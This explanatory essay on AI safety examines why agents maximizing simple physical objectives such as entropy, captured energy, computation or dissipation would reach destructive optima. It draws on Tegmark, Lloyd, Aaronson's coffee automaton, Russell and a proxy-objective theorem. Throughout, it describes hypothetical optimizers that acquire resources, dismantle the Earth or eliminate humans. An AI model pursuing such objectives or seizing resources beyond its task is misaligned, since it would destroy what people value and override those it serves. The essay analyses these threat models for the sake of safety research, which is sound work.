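# Why the optima of simple physical objectives tend to be destructive

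## The question and the concepts it needs

A physical objective is a goal stated in the terms of physics, such as capturing more energy, producing more entropy or performing more computation. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, have long worried that an agent that maximized one of these quantities would probably dismantle living things, cities and most other complex arrangements of matter in the process. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) turned this worry into an argument against the hope for a "friendly AI", a superintelligent system that would safeguard humanity and its values.

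### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark argues that an agent's goal can become undefined as the agent learns more. Almost any agent does better with a more accurate model of the world, so a capable one will keep improving its model. An AI trying to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven might encourage compassion and church attendance until it reached a complete scientific account of human beings and found no souls in it. Its goal would then refer to nothing. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to "maximize the meaningfulness of human life", because words like "meaningful" and "happy" get their meaning from human evolution and may have no rigorous definition. He concludes that only goals defined purely in terms of physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as the agent grows more intelligent.

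He then looks for a physical quantity worth maximizing. His candidates are entropy, the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism (humans, say, or *E. coli*), "causal entropy" (a proxy for how many future opportunities remain open), the agent's ability to predict the future, the computational capacity of the universe, and the amount of consciousness in it. He rejects entropy because, without gravity, it is highest in a uniform, unchanging world. He also worries about maximizing consciousness, because ten billion people in unbearable suffering might score higher than nine billion happy ones. He finds no candidate that is both definable and desirable, and no reason to expect that maximizing any definable one would guarantee human survival.

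Finally, humans appear to be "a historical accident" rather than the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. An agent with a rigorously defined goal could therefore score higher by eliminating them.

Physical goals are less certain to stay defined than they seem, because theories of physics get revised too. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for the moment when an agent replaces its model of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. In his leading example, an agent that knows only classical physics tries to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and it no longer knows how to score a state.

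Some goals do survive when an agent revises its model of the world. In a toy case of de Blanc's, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then discovers that there are five. A search for the translation under which each model best predicts the other maps the old right end to the new one, as desired, though de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved when a concept is guaranteed to carry over. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other's if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine it and the observations are independent of one another once its value is known.

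Their standard example is temperature. Distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium share a temperature, and their detailed states are otherwise independent. The classical agent's goal might therefore have survived if its designer had defined it in terms of what the chunks have in common instead of atoms, provided the new theory left the predictions about those chunks unchanged. But the two conditions are not specific to physics. Concepts from ordinary life could meet them approximately, so Tegmark's "only" is too strong.

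Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated "Tegmark's physics challenge" as one of four arguments against Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's standard theory of AI goals. The theory holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Häggström judged the arguments far from conclusive. The question about extremes remains whether or not the arguments succeed, since a designer might choose a physical goal simply because it is exact and easy to write down.

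### Objectives and optima

An *objective* is a function that gives every state or history of the world a number, which an agent tries to make as large as possible. An *optimum* is a state or history that scores highest among those the agent can reach. An agent that starts on Earth with limited time and energy cannot reach every arrangement of matter that the laws of physics allow.

A *simple objective* is one with a short exact description, such as "total entropy". By this standard, only some of Tegmark's candidates are simple. The entropy of a gas takes a line or two to define, but "the share of matter in human form" would take a great deal of text because it requires defining a human being in terms of particles.

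A *structured state* is an arrangement of matter that is neither uniform nor random, such as an organism or a city. An optimum is *destructive* if structured states that existed at the start are gone or degraded. The word describes an outcome and implies no hostile motive. For example, a new reservoir destroys the village in the valley it floods, even if the engineers wished the villagers no harm.

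### Entropy and the choice of what to ignore

Ten coin tosses can illustrate what entropy measures. In the open textbook chapter *Probability*, Redish counts 1,024 ways the coins can land, of which 1 shows ten heads and 252 show five. A *microstate* is the exact arrangement of all the parts, in this case which side each coin shows. A *macrostate* is the set of all arrangements that look the same at a coarser scale, such as "five heads." Every sequence is equally likely, so five heads turns up more often than ten only because more sequences produce it.

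*Entropy* is the logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is that number and k is a constant that sets the units. With k equal to 1, ten heads has entropy ln 1 = 0 and five heads has ln 252, about 5.5.

Timberlake (2010), in *The Statistical Interpretation of Entropy*, uses a classroom game to show why entropy tends to rise. Students lay out 20 coins, all heads up, then repeatedly roll a 20-sided die and turn over the coin with that number. When 17 coins show heads, 17 of the 20 possible rolls bring the row closer to an even split and 3 take it further away. The row therefore drifts toward ten heads and ten tails, although nothing pulls it there. If heads stands for "in the left half of the box" and tails for "in the right half", the same game describes a gas spreading out. For a gas with a realistic number of particles, the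 imbalance is enormous. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) write in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* that, at any given energy, the macrostate of thermal equilibrium usually accounts for something like 99.99% or more of the possibilities.

The rule that sorts microstates into macrostates is called a *coarse-graining*, and someone has to choose it. One rule for ten coins is to count the total heads. A finer rule is to count heads separately in the left five coins and the right five. The same row, with five heads on the left and five tails on the right, has entropy 5.5 under the first rule, which groups it with 251 other rows, and zero under the finer rule, which puts it in a group of its own. A theorem in *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermalization in closed systems* (2018) shows that, in the general quantum case, an observer who can make finer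 distinctions assigns the same state a lower entropy. Physicists choose the rule to suit the problem. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses one coarse-graining for how energy is spread through space, another for the energy levels of the whole system, and another for a small system and its surroundings.

Goldstein and colleagues concede that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique precise definition, but they argue that the arbitrariness shrinks as the number of particles grows. Using no coarse-graining at all is a bigger problem. The Gibbs entropy, which physicists calculate from a probability distribution over exact microstates, never changes in an isolated system that follows the exact laws of motion. An agent that tried to maximize the Gibbs entropy of an isolated universe would get the same score whatever it did, so "maximize entropy" can guide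 an agent's choices only once someone has decided which details to ignore.

### Measuring structure

Entropy does not measure structure. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, point out that the usual entropy measures are all highest for random objects, while a measure of what makes an object interesting should be low for both simple and random objects.

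The *description length* of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. It differs greatly among three strings of 3,000 characters, roughly a page each, that use 26 letters and a space: a single letter repeated, a random string, and a page of English. A one-line loop can output the repeated letter. A typical random string has no pattern to exploit, so its program must contain the whole string, about 14,300 bits. The compression experiments in *LLMZip* (2023), which used the language model LLaMA-7B to predict each next piece of text, reduced English to between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character, or about 2,100 to 2,500 bits for the page. These figures are somewhat low because, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes, a language model has learned the language in advance, while ordinary compression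 programs start with no such knowledge. A program that had to include its own knowledge of English would be longer. The page of English still falls between the other two strings, so it has neither the largest nor the smallest description length.

*Apparent complexity* is the description length of a state after its fine random detail has been smoothed away. Aaronson and colleagues estimated it for a simulated cup of coffee, a grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half, in which neighboring particles swap places at random. They averaged each cell with its neighbors, sorted the averages into three levels and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size of the raw grid, their estimate of entropy, rose as the liquids mixed. The compressed size of the smoothed grid, their estimate of apparent complexity, rose and then fell. In a variant whose particles don't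 interact, most of that rise disappeared once they corrected for cells that flickered between two levels, so the result depends on how the smoothing is done.

They matter even more for text. Averaging letter frequencies over blocks of the page would make English look about as uniform as the random string. A rule that keeps dictionary words of four letters or more and blanks out the rest would leave the English largely intact and the random string nearly empty, but whoever wrote that rule already knew what to look for. For physical systems, Aaronson and colleagues reasonably reply that forces act locally in space, so it is natural to average over neighboring regions. The equivalent for a library is harder to identify.

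*Sophistication* is meant to avoid that choice. It measures the part of an object's shortest description that records regularities rather than random detail. The description has two stages. The first specifies a set S of objects that share the regularities, and the second specifies which member of S is the object. Together they take K(S) + log₂|S| bits, where K(S) is the description length of the set and |S| is the number of its members. Sophistication is the smallest K(S) for which this total stays within a small constant of the object's description length. For the repeated letter, S can contain just that one string, which is easy to describe. For the random string, S can be the set of all strings of the same length, which is also easy to describe, and nearly all of the 14,300 bits specify the member. For the page of English, S would have to capture spelling, grammar and subject matter.

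The definition gives the right order in principle but is close to unusable in practice. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's rules out any proof, within a given formal system, that a particular string has sophistication above a certain constant. Aaronson and colleagues add that a short random process with a simple starting state almost always yields outputs of low sophistication, including the half-mixed coffee. Finzi and colleagues propose limiting the computing time. Their "epiplexity" is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of some data while running within a fixed time. Random data scores close to zero, and so does the output of a good pseudorandom generator, because no fast program can distinguish it from noise. The drawback is that the score depends on the observer's computing power.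 Anyone who wants to write "structure" into an objective must first choose a smoothing rule or a limit on computing time.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who argue that simple physical objectives have destructive optima often run three claims together:

- The optimum is simple.
- The optimum omits what people value.
- The route to the optimum consumes what people value.

Simplicity here has to mean low apparent complexity, which is a short description after fine detail is smoothed out. The exact microstate of a gas at maximum entropy has an enormous description length, but the smoothed state has almost nothing to describe. Whether other quantities have equally simple extremes has to be worked out from the physics of each one. A simple optimum also need not hurt anyone. An agent that only wants ten coins to lie heads up reaches a completely uniform optimum without taking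 anything from anyone else.

Omission concerns how much information a short description can give about things that take a long description to specify. It does not require a simple outcome, since a universe full of computing machinery might be intricate at every scale and have nobody in it. Omission is also not harmful on its own, since the coin objective leaves out all of humanity and does it no harm.

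Consumption concerns resources, and it can happen even when the objective counts the thing people care about. An agent that maximizes the number of trees standing in 2100 may cut down an old forest to plant trees closer together. To argue that an agent will consume existing things, one has to show that they take up land, matter or energy it could use to raise its score, or that they could get in its way. The theorems about power-seeking are relevant to this claim.

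Tegmark moves rather quickly from the claim that the optimum leaves humans out to the claim that an agent pursuing it would eliminate them. If humans are not the optimal solution to any physics problem, the best reachable state for a physical objective probably doesn't include them. But an agent gains by removing them only if keeping them would make its objective harder to achieve. Tegmark could fill this gap with a premise he takes from Omohundro, that an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to acquire more resources. The argument for elimination would then depend on how much the agent could gain from the resources humans use, and very little on whether humans arose by accident.

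## What the extremes of entropy, energy and computation look like

How much an agent would gain from the matter in living things depends on what it would have to turn that matter into. Physics largely determines this when the objective is entropy or computation. When the objective is captured energy or copies of one organism, much depends on how the designer words it.

### Entropy without gravity

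The simplest case is a gas in a sealed box, where gravity is too weak to matter. At maximum entropy, the gas is spread evenly, and its density and temperature describe the whole box at a coarse scale. An agent maximizing the entropy of a box with more interesting contents would even out every difference in temperature, pressure and chemical makeup that it could. Living cells depend on such differences. A nerve cell, for instance, can fire only because it keeps more sodium outside its membrane than inside.

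Living things stay far from equilibrium partly because barriers slow the approach to it. Wood and oxygen have less entropy than the carbon dioxide, water vapor and heat they could turn into, yet a wooden house can stand for centuries because the reaction needs a flame to start it. According to Wolfram's *Explanations based on constraints*, the rule that atoms settle into the arrangement with the least energy works well for simple molecules, but for the complicated molecules of living things, it is usually more useful to know how the molecule formed. Much of the structure on Earth survives because matter has not reached an extreme of entropy or energy, and a capable agent seeking that extreme could overcome the barriers that preserve this structure.

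### Gravity and black holes

Gravity changes which state has the most entropy. A large enough cloud of gas contracts instead of spreading out. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* attributes this to clumped states having more entropy, with black holes having the most. *Gravity, Entropy, and Cosmology* (2009) gives a more careful account. The contracting cloud itself loses entropy, because its shrinking volume lowers its entropy more than its rising temperature raises it. But the cloud also gives off heat, and the radiation gains more entropy than the cloud loses. The contraction can pause while an energy source such as nuclear fusion replaces the lost heat, and it resumes when that source runs out. Systems dominated by gravity therefore have no equilibrium state unless black holes count as one.

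A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. The horizon's radius is proportional to the mass, so the entropy grows with the square of the mass. With Boltzmann's constant equal to 1, *Black holes in the classical and quantum world* (2023) gives the entropy as about 10⁷⁷ × (M/M☉)², where M is the mass of the black hole and M☉ the mass of the Sun. For the Sun itself, it suggests a crude estimate based on the entropy of a gas being roughly equal to the number of its particles. Dividing the Sun's mass by the mass of a proton gives about 10⁵⁷, so a black hole as heavy as the Sun would have about 10²⁰ times the Sun's entropy. *Entropy of Intermediate-Mass Black Holes* (2009) notes that the Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself, so an agent would have to crush it or drop it into an existing one.

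A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so matter has the most entropy when it is all in one black hole. Two equal black holes that merge can end up with twice the entropy they had apart. *Remarks on black hole entropy* (2018) considers one kilogram of matter falling into a black hole of ten billion solar masses. By the formula, the increase is about 10⁵⁷, as much as the entropy of a star. By the particle-count estimate, the kilogram had an entropy of only about 10²⁷. The increase is practically the same whether the kilogram was gravel or books.

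The table below compares these figures with some larger ones. The two totals for black holes across the observable universe come from Carroll and Chen's *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time*. The figures for the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe) and for the cosmic event horizon come from *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* by Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024).

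| | Approximate entropy |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 10⁵⁷ |
| A black hole with the Sun's mass | 10⁷⁷ |
| The cosmic microwave background | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| All supermassive black holes today | 10⁹⁹ or more |
| All the universe's mass in one black hole | 10¹²¹ |
| The cosmic event horizon | 3 × 10¹²² |

Even a giant black hole slowly evaporates into thin radiation, and *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions* (2017) notes that this raises entropy further. Carroll and Chen argue that systems with gravity usually evolve toward empty space in the end.

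The optimum also depends on which entropy the designer counts. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, light from beyond a certain distance will never reach an observer. That boundary is the cosmic event horizon, and physicists assign it an entropy. *Thermal gravity, black holes and cosmological entropy* mentions that adding a black hole to an otherwise empty universe of this kind lowers the total horizon entropy. An agent whose score included the cosmic horizon would therefore end up favoring empty space. If the score left it out and the deadline came before the black holes evaporated, the agent would favor one enormous black hole. Both outcomes are easy to describe, since a few numbers such as mass and spin are generally enough to distinguish black holes from a distance.

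Carroll and Chen suggest that a tiny region of nearly empty space occasionally begins to inflate, expanding extremely fast and creating new universes like ours. Total entropy would then grow without limit. An agent that could trigger such events might keep producing regions with stars and planets, but the structures in its original universe would still be gone.

### Computation

According to Landauer's principle, when a computer erases one bit of information, it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This is because the exact laws of motion never merge two different microstates into one. If a memory cell ends up at 0 whether it started at 0 or 1, the difference between the two starting states has to be carried elsewhere, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum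 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

This limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing as such. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd recounts Charles Bennett's 1973 result that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, which in principle dissipate no energy. In practice every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so a computer that runs for a very long time needs somewhere to put the resulting entropy.

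*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) shows that anything not yet in equilibrium can be used to clear bits. For example, a hot object and a cold one can drive an engine that clears bits until their temperatures are equal. A system can clear (S_max − S)/ln 2 bits, where S is its present entropy and S_max is the most it could have with the same energy, so a system further from equilibrium is more useful as fuel.

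Bennett and colleagues were replying to the suggestion that alien civilizations might be lying dormant until the universe gets colder, when each erasure will take less energy. They conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run down every thermodynamic difference within it. By then the contents of the universe would look like heat death. Even inert matter is worth taking, because it can form containers that trap radiation for later use. They add that one might hope such a civilization would keep a few stars as "a grand public art project", but their calculation gives no reason to do so. An agent that wants as many irreversible operations as possible over all time would therefore produce much the same end state as an agent that maximizes entropy.

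An agent that wants the most operations per second has a different optimum. Lloyd calculated the limits for a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If all its mass counts as energy, E = mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more parts makes each part slower but leaves the total rate unchanged.

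A computer's memory depends on how many distinct states its matter can be in, so memory is greatest when entropy is greatest. Lloyd puts the limit at about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, becoming a plasma at roughly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with a bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An agent could increase that speed by a factor of about 50 billion by converting the atoms to energy.

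Lloyd does not expect anyone to build such a machine. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to flow through a single liter, slightly more power than the Sun gives off. He also considers compressing the kilogram into a black hole, which would run at the same speed with far less memory. It would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, having performed at most some 10³² operations. The ordinary-matter computer does more than that in a hundred-millionth of a second, so an agent trying to maximize total operations would do much worse with the black hole.

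From outside, the plasma would look uniform, and its apparent complexity would be close to zero. But its exact state would be under complete control, and it could be running any computation, including a simulation of people. A simulated city and a program that counts upward forever score the same if they use the same number of operations. The optimum might therefore contain minds, but the objective would not make that more likely than a very large counter.

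### Captured energy and copies of one organism

Because energy is conserved, an agent can't change the total energy of a closed system. The objective "capture as much energy as possible" therefore has to specify a boundary, such as the walls of the agent's batteries, and count only the energy inside it. Sunlight that falls on a leaf is a loss by this measure. The arrangement that captures the most energy from a star would be a complete shell of collectors around it. An agent could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, but the exact maximum has no gap.

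Matter is the larger source of energy. As Lloyd points out, most of the energy in ordinary objects is in their mass. Earth's mass is equivalent to all the energy the Sun will give off in about the next 45 million years. An agent able to release and store that energy would do better on its objective by destroying the planet. If the designer counted mass itself as stored energy, the agent would only need to move matter into its store, and a large enough store would eventually collapse into a black hole.

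One of Tegmark's candidates is the fraction of all matter in the form of one kind of organism. Although this objective counts something alive, maximizing it would be just as bad for everything else, because the agent would convert other species, soil, oceans and stars into that organism. If the organism were human, the agent would also have to fuse a great deal of gas into heavier elements, since most ordinary matter in the universe is hydrogen and helium, while a human body is mostly oxygen and carbon by weight.

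Maximizing the fraction of mass that is human bodies would not protect humans much either, because every kilogram of food, air and housing lowers that fraction. If only the fraction at a final moment matters, the optimum is a crowd of people with nothing to eat or breathe. If the fraction counts at every moment, the agent has to provide minimal life support, unless frozen bodies also count, in which case freezing everyone takes fewer resources.

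This optimum is intricate, unlike a gas in equilibrium, but it has hardly any variety. A program that prints many identical copies needs only a description of one copy and the number of copies to print. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or 9 million bits at two bits per letter. Carroll and Chen put the mass of the observable universe at around 10²² solar masses, enough for very roughly 10⁶⁷ bacteria. That number fits in fewer than 230 bits, so a universe packed with identical bacteria would take hardly more bits to describe than one bacterium.

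### The coffee automaton

The smooth, hot gas that filled the early universe and the state of maximum entropy are both easy to describe. Stars, planets and people appear between the two. Aaronson and colleagues simulated a cup of coffee to find out whether they could measure how structure appears and then disappears on the way to equilibrium.

The cup is an n by n grid of cells that can follow either of two rules. Under the interacting rule, each cell holds exactly one particle, either coffee or cream, and each step swaps one randomly chosen pair of neighboring particles of different types. Under the non-interacting rule, the coffee is a background, and at each step every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction. Any number of cream particles can share a cell.

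When Aaronson and colleagues rounded the smoothed averages to three levels, apparent complexity rose and then fell under both rules. They repeated the experiment on grids of different sizes. Peak entropy grew in proportion to the grid's area, while peak complexity grew in proportion to the length of its side. The time to reach peak complexity also grew with the area.

Rounding caused a problem when the smoothed picture faded gradually from light to dark. Some row always lies on the border between two levels, and tiny random differences push its cells to one side or the other. The compression program has to record these differences even though they correspond to nothing interesting in the cup. The researchers therefore switched to seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's majority to match the majority. After this change, the hump in the complexity curve flattened out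 under the non-interacting rule but remained under the interacting one.

They also proved that complexity stays low when particles don't interact. Each cream particle wanders independently, so the number in a large enough square is very unlikely to stray far from its average. The averages depend only on the row and the time, and a short program can calculate them. Apart from small rounding corrections, describing the smoothed picture of a grid n cells wide after t steps therefore takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits, plus a constant for the program. For a grid a million cells wide after a trillion steps, that is about 60 bits plus the constant.

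Within days of posting the paper, Aaronson and colleagues heard from Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, who had found a serious error in the result for interacting particles. Complexity never becomes large under the interacting rule either. This follows from Liggett's *Distributional Limits for the Symmetric Exclusion Process* (2007), on particles that swap places at random. The number of particles in any region has exactly the same distribution as a sum of independent coin tosses with suitable biases, so the argument for non-interacting particles carries over. If anything, collisions make the mixture more even, since particles that exclude one another tend to spread out more than independent ones (*A limit theorem for particle current in the symmetric exclusion process*, 2010).

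Aaronson now thinks the remaining hump was probably leftover flicker. The way the hump grew fits that explanation, because a border across the cup is as long as the cup is wide.

Later attempts to reproduce the pattern don't make it more convincing. The programmer MathisFederico, in *The Coffee Automaton*, updated the original code and got a similar curve for interacting particles but no rise for non-interacting ones. The rerun used the same three-level rounding, so it probably reproduced the flicker too. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, simulated a one-dimensional cup, averaged 20 runs and sorted the result into 12 shades. The number of separate bands of color went from 2 at the start to 12 and finally to 1. Ruijgrok concludes that apparent complexity behaves as expected. But the 12 bands are steps in a smooth fade from white to black,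 and a short program that solves the diffusion equation could print them all. The rise depends on using a compression program that cannot use the equation.

Simple diffusion is a poor model of how structure forms. Aaronson and colleagues still defend the general idea and suggest a different system, in which the tip of a tendril of cream wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail behind it. They hope to prove that this system's complexity becomes large. In the comments on the paper's announcement, Aaronson and Carroll also agreed that the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbors, is a good example. When the grid is very cold and in a magnetic field, all the magnets point the same way. When it is very hot, they point at random. Near a critical temperature in between, they form patches of every size. An agent that minimized the grid's energy would destroy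 the patches, and so would one that maximized its entropy. However, the pattern depends on temperature rather than time, and Aaronson admits that looking at a picture of it doesn't prove that its complexity is high.

The error has little effect on the argument about optima. That argument requires structure to be gone at maximum entropy, which follows from how easy equilibrium is to describe. It doesn't depend on structure appearing along the way in every system, since Earth already has plenty. If a quantity rises both while structure forms and while it decays, it reaches its maximum after structure has peaked. An agent's early behavior could therefore be misleading. Entropy was rising while galaxies and planets formed, so an entropy maximizer might appear to build structure for a time.

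Some measures of complexity keep growing after a system reaches equilibrium. One is the quantum complexity of a state, which is roughly the number of elementary steps needed to prepare it from a simple one. *Large deviations in quantum dynamics and complexity* (2026) explains that the time to reach equilibrium grows at most as a power of the system's size. But quantum complexity is expected to keep rising for a time that grows exponentially with the size. An organism could not use this complexity to live, because it lies in ever finer details of the quantum state, while measurements of any small region already show equilibrium.

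### Whether maximizing dissipation would favor life

Living things are good at dissipating energy, which means turning concentrated, useful energy into heat. A more hopeful possibility is therefore that an agent told to maximize dissipation would try to create more of them.

The oldest version of this idea is Alfred Lotka's 1922 proposal that evolution tends to maximize the flow of energy through living things. Bettencourt explains the reasoning in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*. Every organism needs available energy from its environment, and organisms that harvest more of it than their rivals can support larger numbers and more total mass. Lotka saw this advantage as natural selection in physical terms. Bettencourt considers the principle true because it follows from the laws of physics.

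The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that something similar may happen before there is any life. In his account of "dissipation-driven adaptation", matter with an outside source of energy can drift toward arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. He starts from a known result about small systems in contact with surroundings at temperature T. A change that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal. When Q is 10 kT, the ratio is about 22,000. Matter that absorbs energy, changes shape and gives off heat is therefore unlikely to change back. Over time, many such changes can accumulate, and the matter can come to look well suited to its energy source.

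Together, these ideas suggest that matter tends to organize into life when energy flows through it. On a planet with steady sunlight, an agent that maximized dissipation might begin by growing plants. But the argument depends on exactly what the agent maximizes.

If an agent's objective is to maximize the total entropy ever produced, life does not add to the total in the long run. The total is the difference between the maximum entropy and the present entropy, and organisms affect only how quickly the world reaches that maximum. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009) points out that life can exist only because entropy has not yet reached a limit. The agent's whole task would be to close the gap that life depends on.

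If the objective is the highest rate at any one moment, the agent's best plan would be to gather as much fuel as it could and release all the energy at once in an explosion. If the objective is the rate summed over the whole future, that is the same as maximizing the total.

The remaining option is to maximize a steady rate of energy flow under constraints. Lotka had this in mind when he wrote that selection maximizes the energy flow "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". These constraints are severe in nature, where organisms have to grow from what is nearby, repair themselves and compete with others that face the same limits. A capable agent would face fewer constraints.

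A conifer forest reflects roughly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches it, while the best black coatings reflect less than a hundredth. But the forest cools itself by evaporating water, which increases the entropy produced per joule, and it grows and maintains itself without the agent's help, so an agent with poor technology might well keep it. Once the agent could easily make panels that cooled and copied themselves, the forest would be taking up space that the panels could use. Long before that, the agent would probably have replaced the forest with whichever plant or microbe dissipated the most energy.

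The difference is far larger for an agent with more time and a longer reach. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates it back to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. This produces roughly 10⁴⁵ units of entropy a year, on the scale used in the table above, most of which a lifeless planet would also produce. The black hole at the center of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million Suns. By the formula for black-hole entropy, dropping one kilogram into it produces as much entropy as the entire Earth does in about 400 million years. The black hole is 26,000 light-years away, so it would matter to an agent that counted the distant future but not to one with a deadline in the next century.

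A system can also dissipate energy without forming any structure. In the same online discussion, Aaronson remarks that the non-interacting coffee cup should use up its free energy (the energy available to do work) at a rate that rises, peaks and then falls, although nothing interesting ever forms in it.

Cosmologists have faced a version of this problem. Profumo and colleagues describe a proposal by Raphael Bousso and collaborators to use the entropy that matter produces as a proxy for the number of observers in a universe. Much of that entropy comes from dust that absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared radiation. The proposal excludes the entropy of horizons, including those of black holes. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) argues that black holes are the primary source of entropy in the universe, far ahead of dust. If the proxy included them, it would be highest in universes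 that produced black holes most efficiently, whether or not those universes had any observers.

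## Why an optimizer uses up what its objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing over n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food did too.

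AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes more of the passage. Just before the remark, Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources because they help it succeed at its task. This suggests why the system would change the neglected variables, since pushing one of them to an extreme often frees resources it can use elsewhere.

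*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is not obviously true. The claim probably holds when a system drives the variables in its objective to values they would never reach naturally, but it is less clearly true when those variables only have to reach ordinary values. A heating system can keep a room at 20 degrees without burning the furniture, but if its objective were to make the room as hot as possible, it would do better by burning the furniture.

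### Optima in corners and optima in the middle

The simplest setting in which neglected variables go to extremes is linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. The limits enclose a many-sided shape, something like a diamond, and the best point is always at one of its corners, as Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, explains. This is because a linear score changes at the same rate however far one has already gone. If one step in some direction raises the score, so does the next, until a limit blocks the way. If sliding along that limit also raises the score, the same reasoning applies until another limit gets in the way. (Two corners can tie, in which case the points between them are equally good.)

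For example, suppose a farmer has 100 hectares. Wheat earns $500 per hectare, barley earns $400 and meadow earns nothing. The most profitable plan is 100 hectares of wheat. Barley gets no land even though the objective includes it. If wheat needs three units of water per hectare, barley needs one, and the farm has 200 units, the best plan becomes 50 hectares of each crop, still with no meadow. In general, some best plan uses no more activities than there are shared limits. With only these two limits, a farmer choosing among a thousand uses for the land needs at most two of those uses to maximize profit.

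Some physical objectives grow linearly or faster with the amount of matter used. The last kilogram adds as much as the first to the maximum speed of Lloyd's computer, and it adds more than the first to the entropy of a black hole. In both cases, the best plan puts all available matter to a single use.

*Akin's Laws*, a list of maxims for spacecraft designers, includes the contrary advice that in nature the optimum is "almost always in the middle somewhere" and that one should distrust claims that it lies at an extreme. Cook's explanation for the conflict is that nature is not linear, although it is often approximately linear over some useful range. The first sack of fertilizer on a field may raise the harvest a lot and the second somewhat less, but too much will kill the crop. Someone who extrapolated the early gains in a straight line would keep adding fertilizer past the point where it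 does harm.

Each rule is right, but about different variables. The engineers' rule applies to a variable that the objective counts and that has diminishing returns. It gives little protection to something the objective omits, because the omitted thing doesn't become more valuable to the optimizer as it gets scarcer. The last hectare of meadow, for example, earns the farmer as little as the first.

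An omitted variable can still settle at an intermediate value if it helps the objective. If the meadow feeds bees that pollinate a crop, the farmer will keep as much meadow as the crop needs, at least until there is a cheaper way to pollinate it. A variable that neither helps nor competes with the objective, such as the color of the barn, may not change at all.

### Attributes that share a budget

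A variable that the objective leaves out can fall to its minimum even when nothing is linear. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved this for a model in which people can change the world only by giving a robot an objective. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. The true value U(s) rises with each attribute.

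People cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what they want but depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy increases with each of those J attributes. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C increases with all L attributes, so raising one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value bᵢ.

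Under these assumptions, if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, that state has every attribute missing from the proxy at its floor. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free part of the budget without affecting the proxy, and use the freed part to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the original state was not the optimum.

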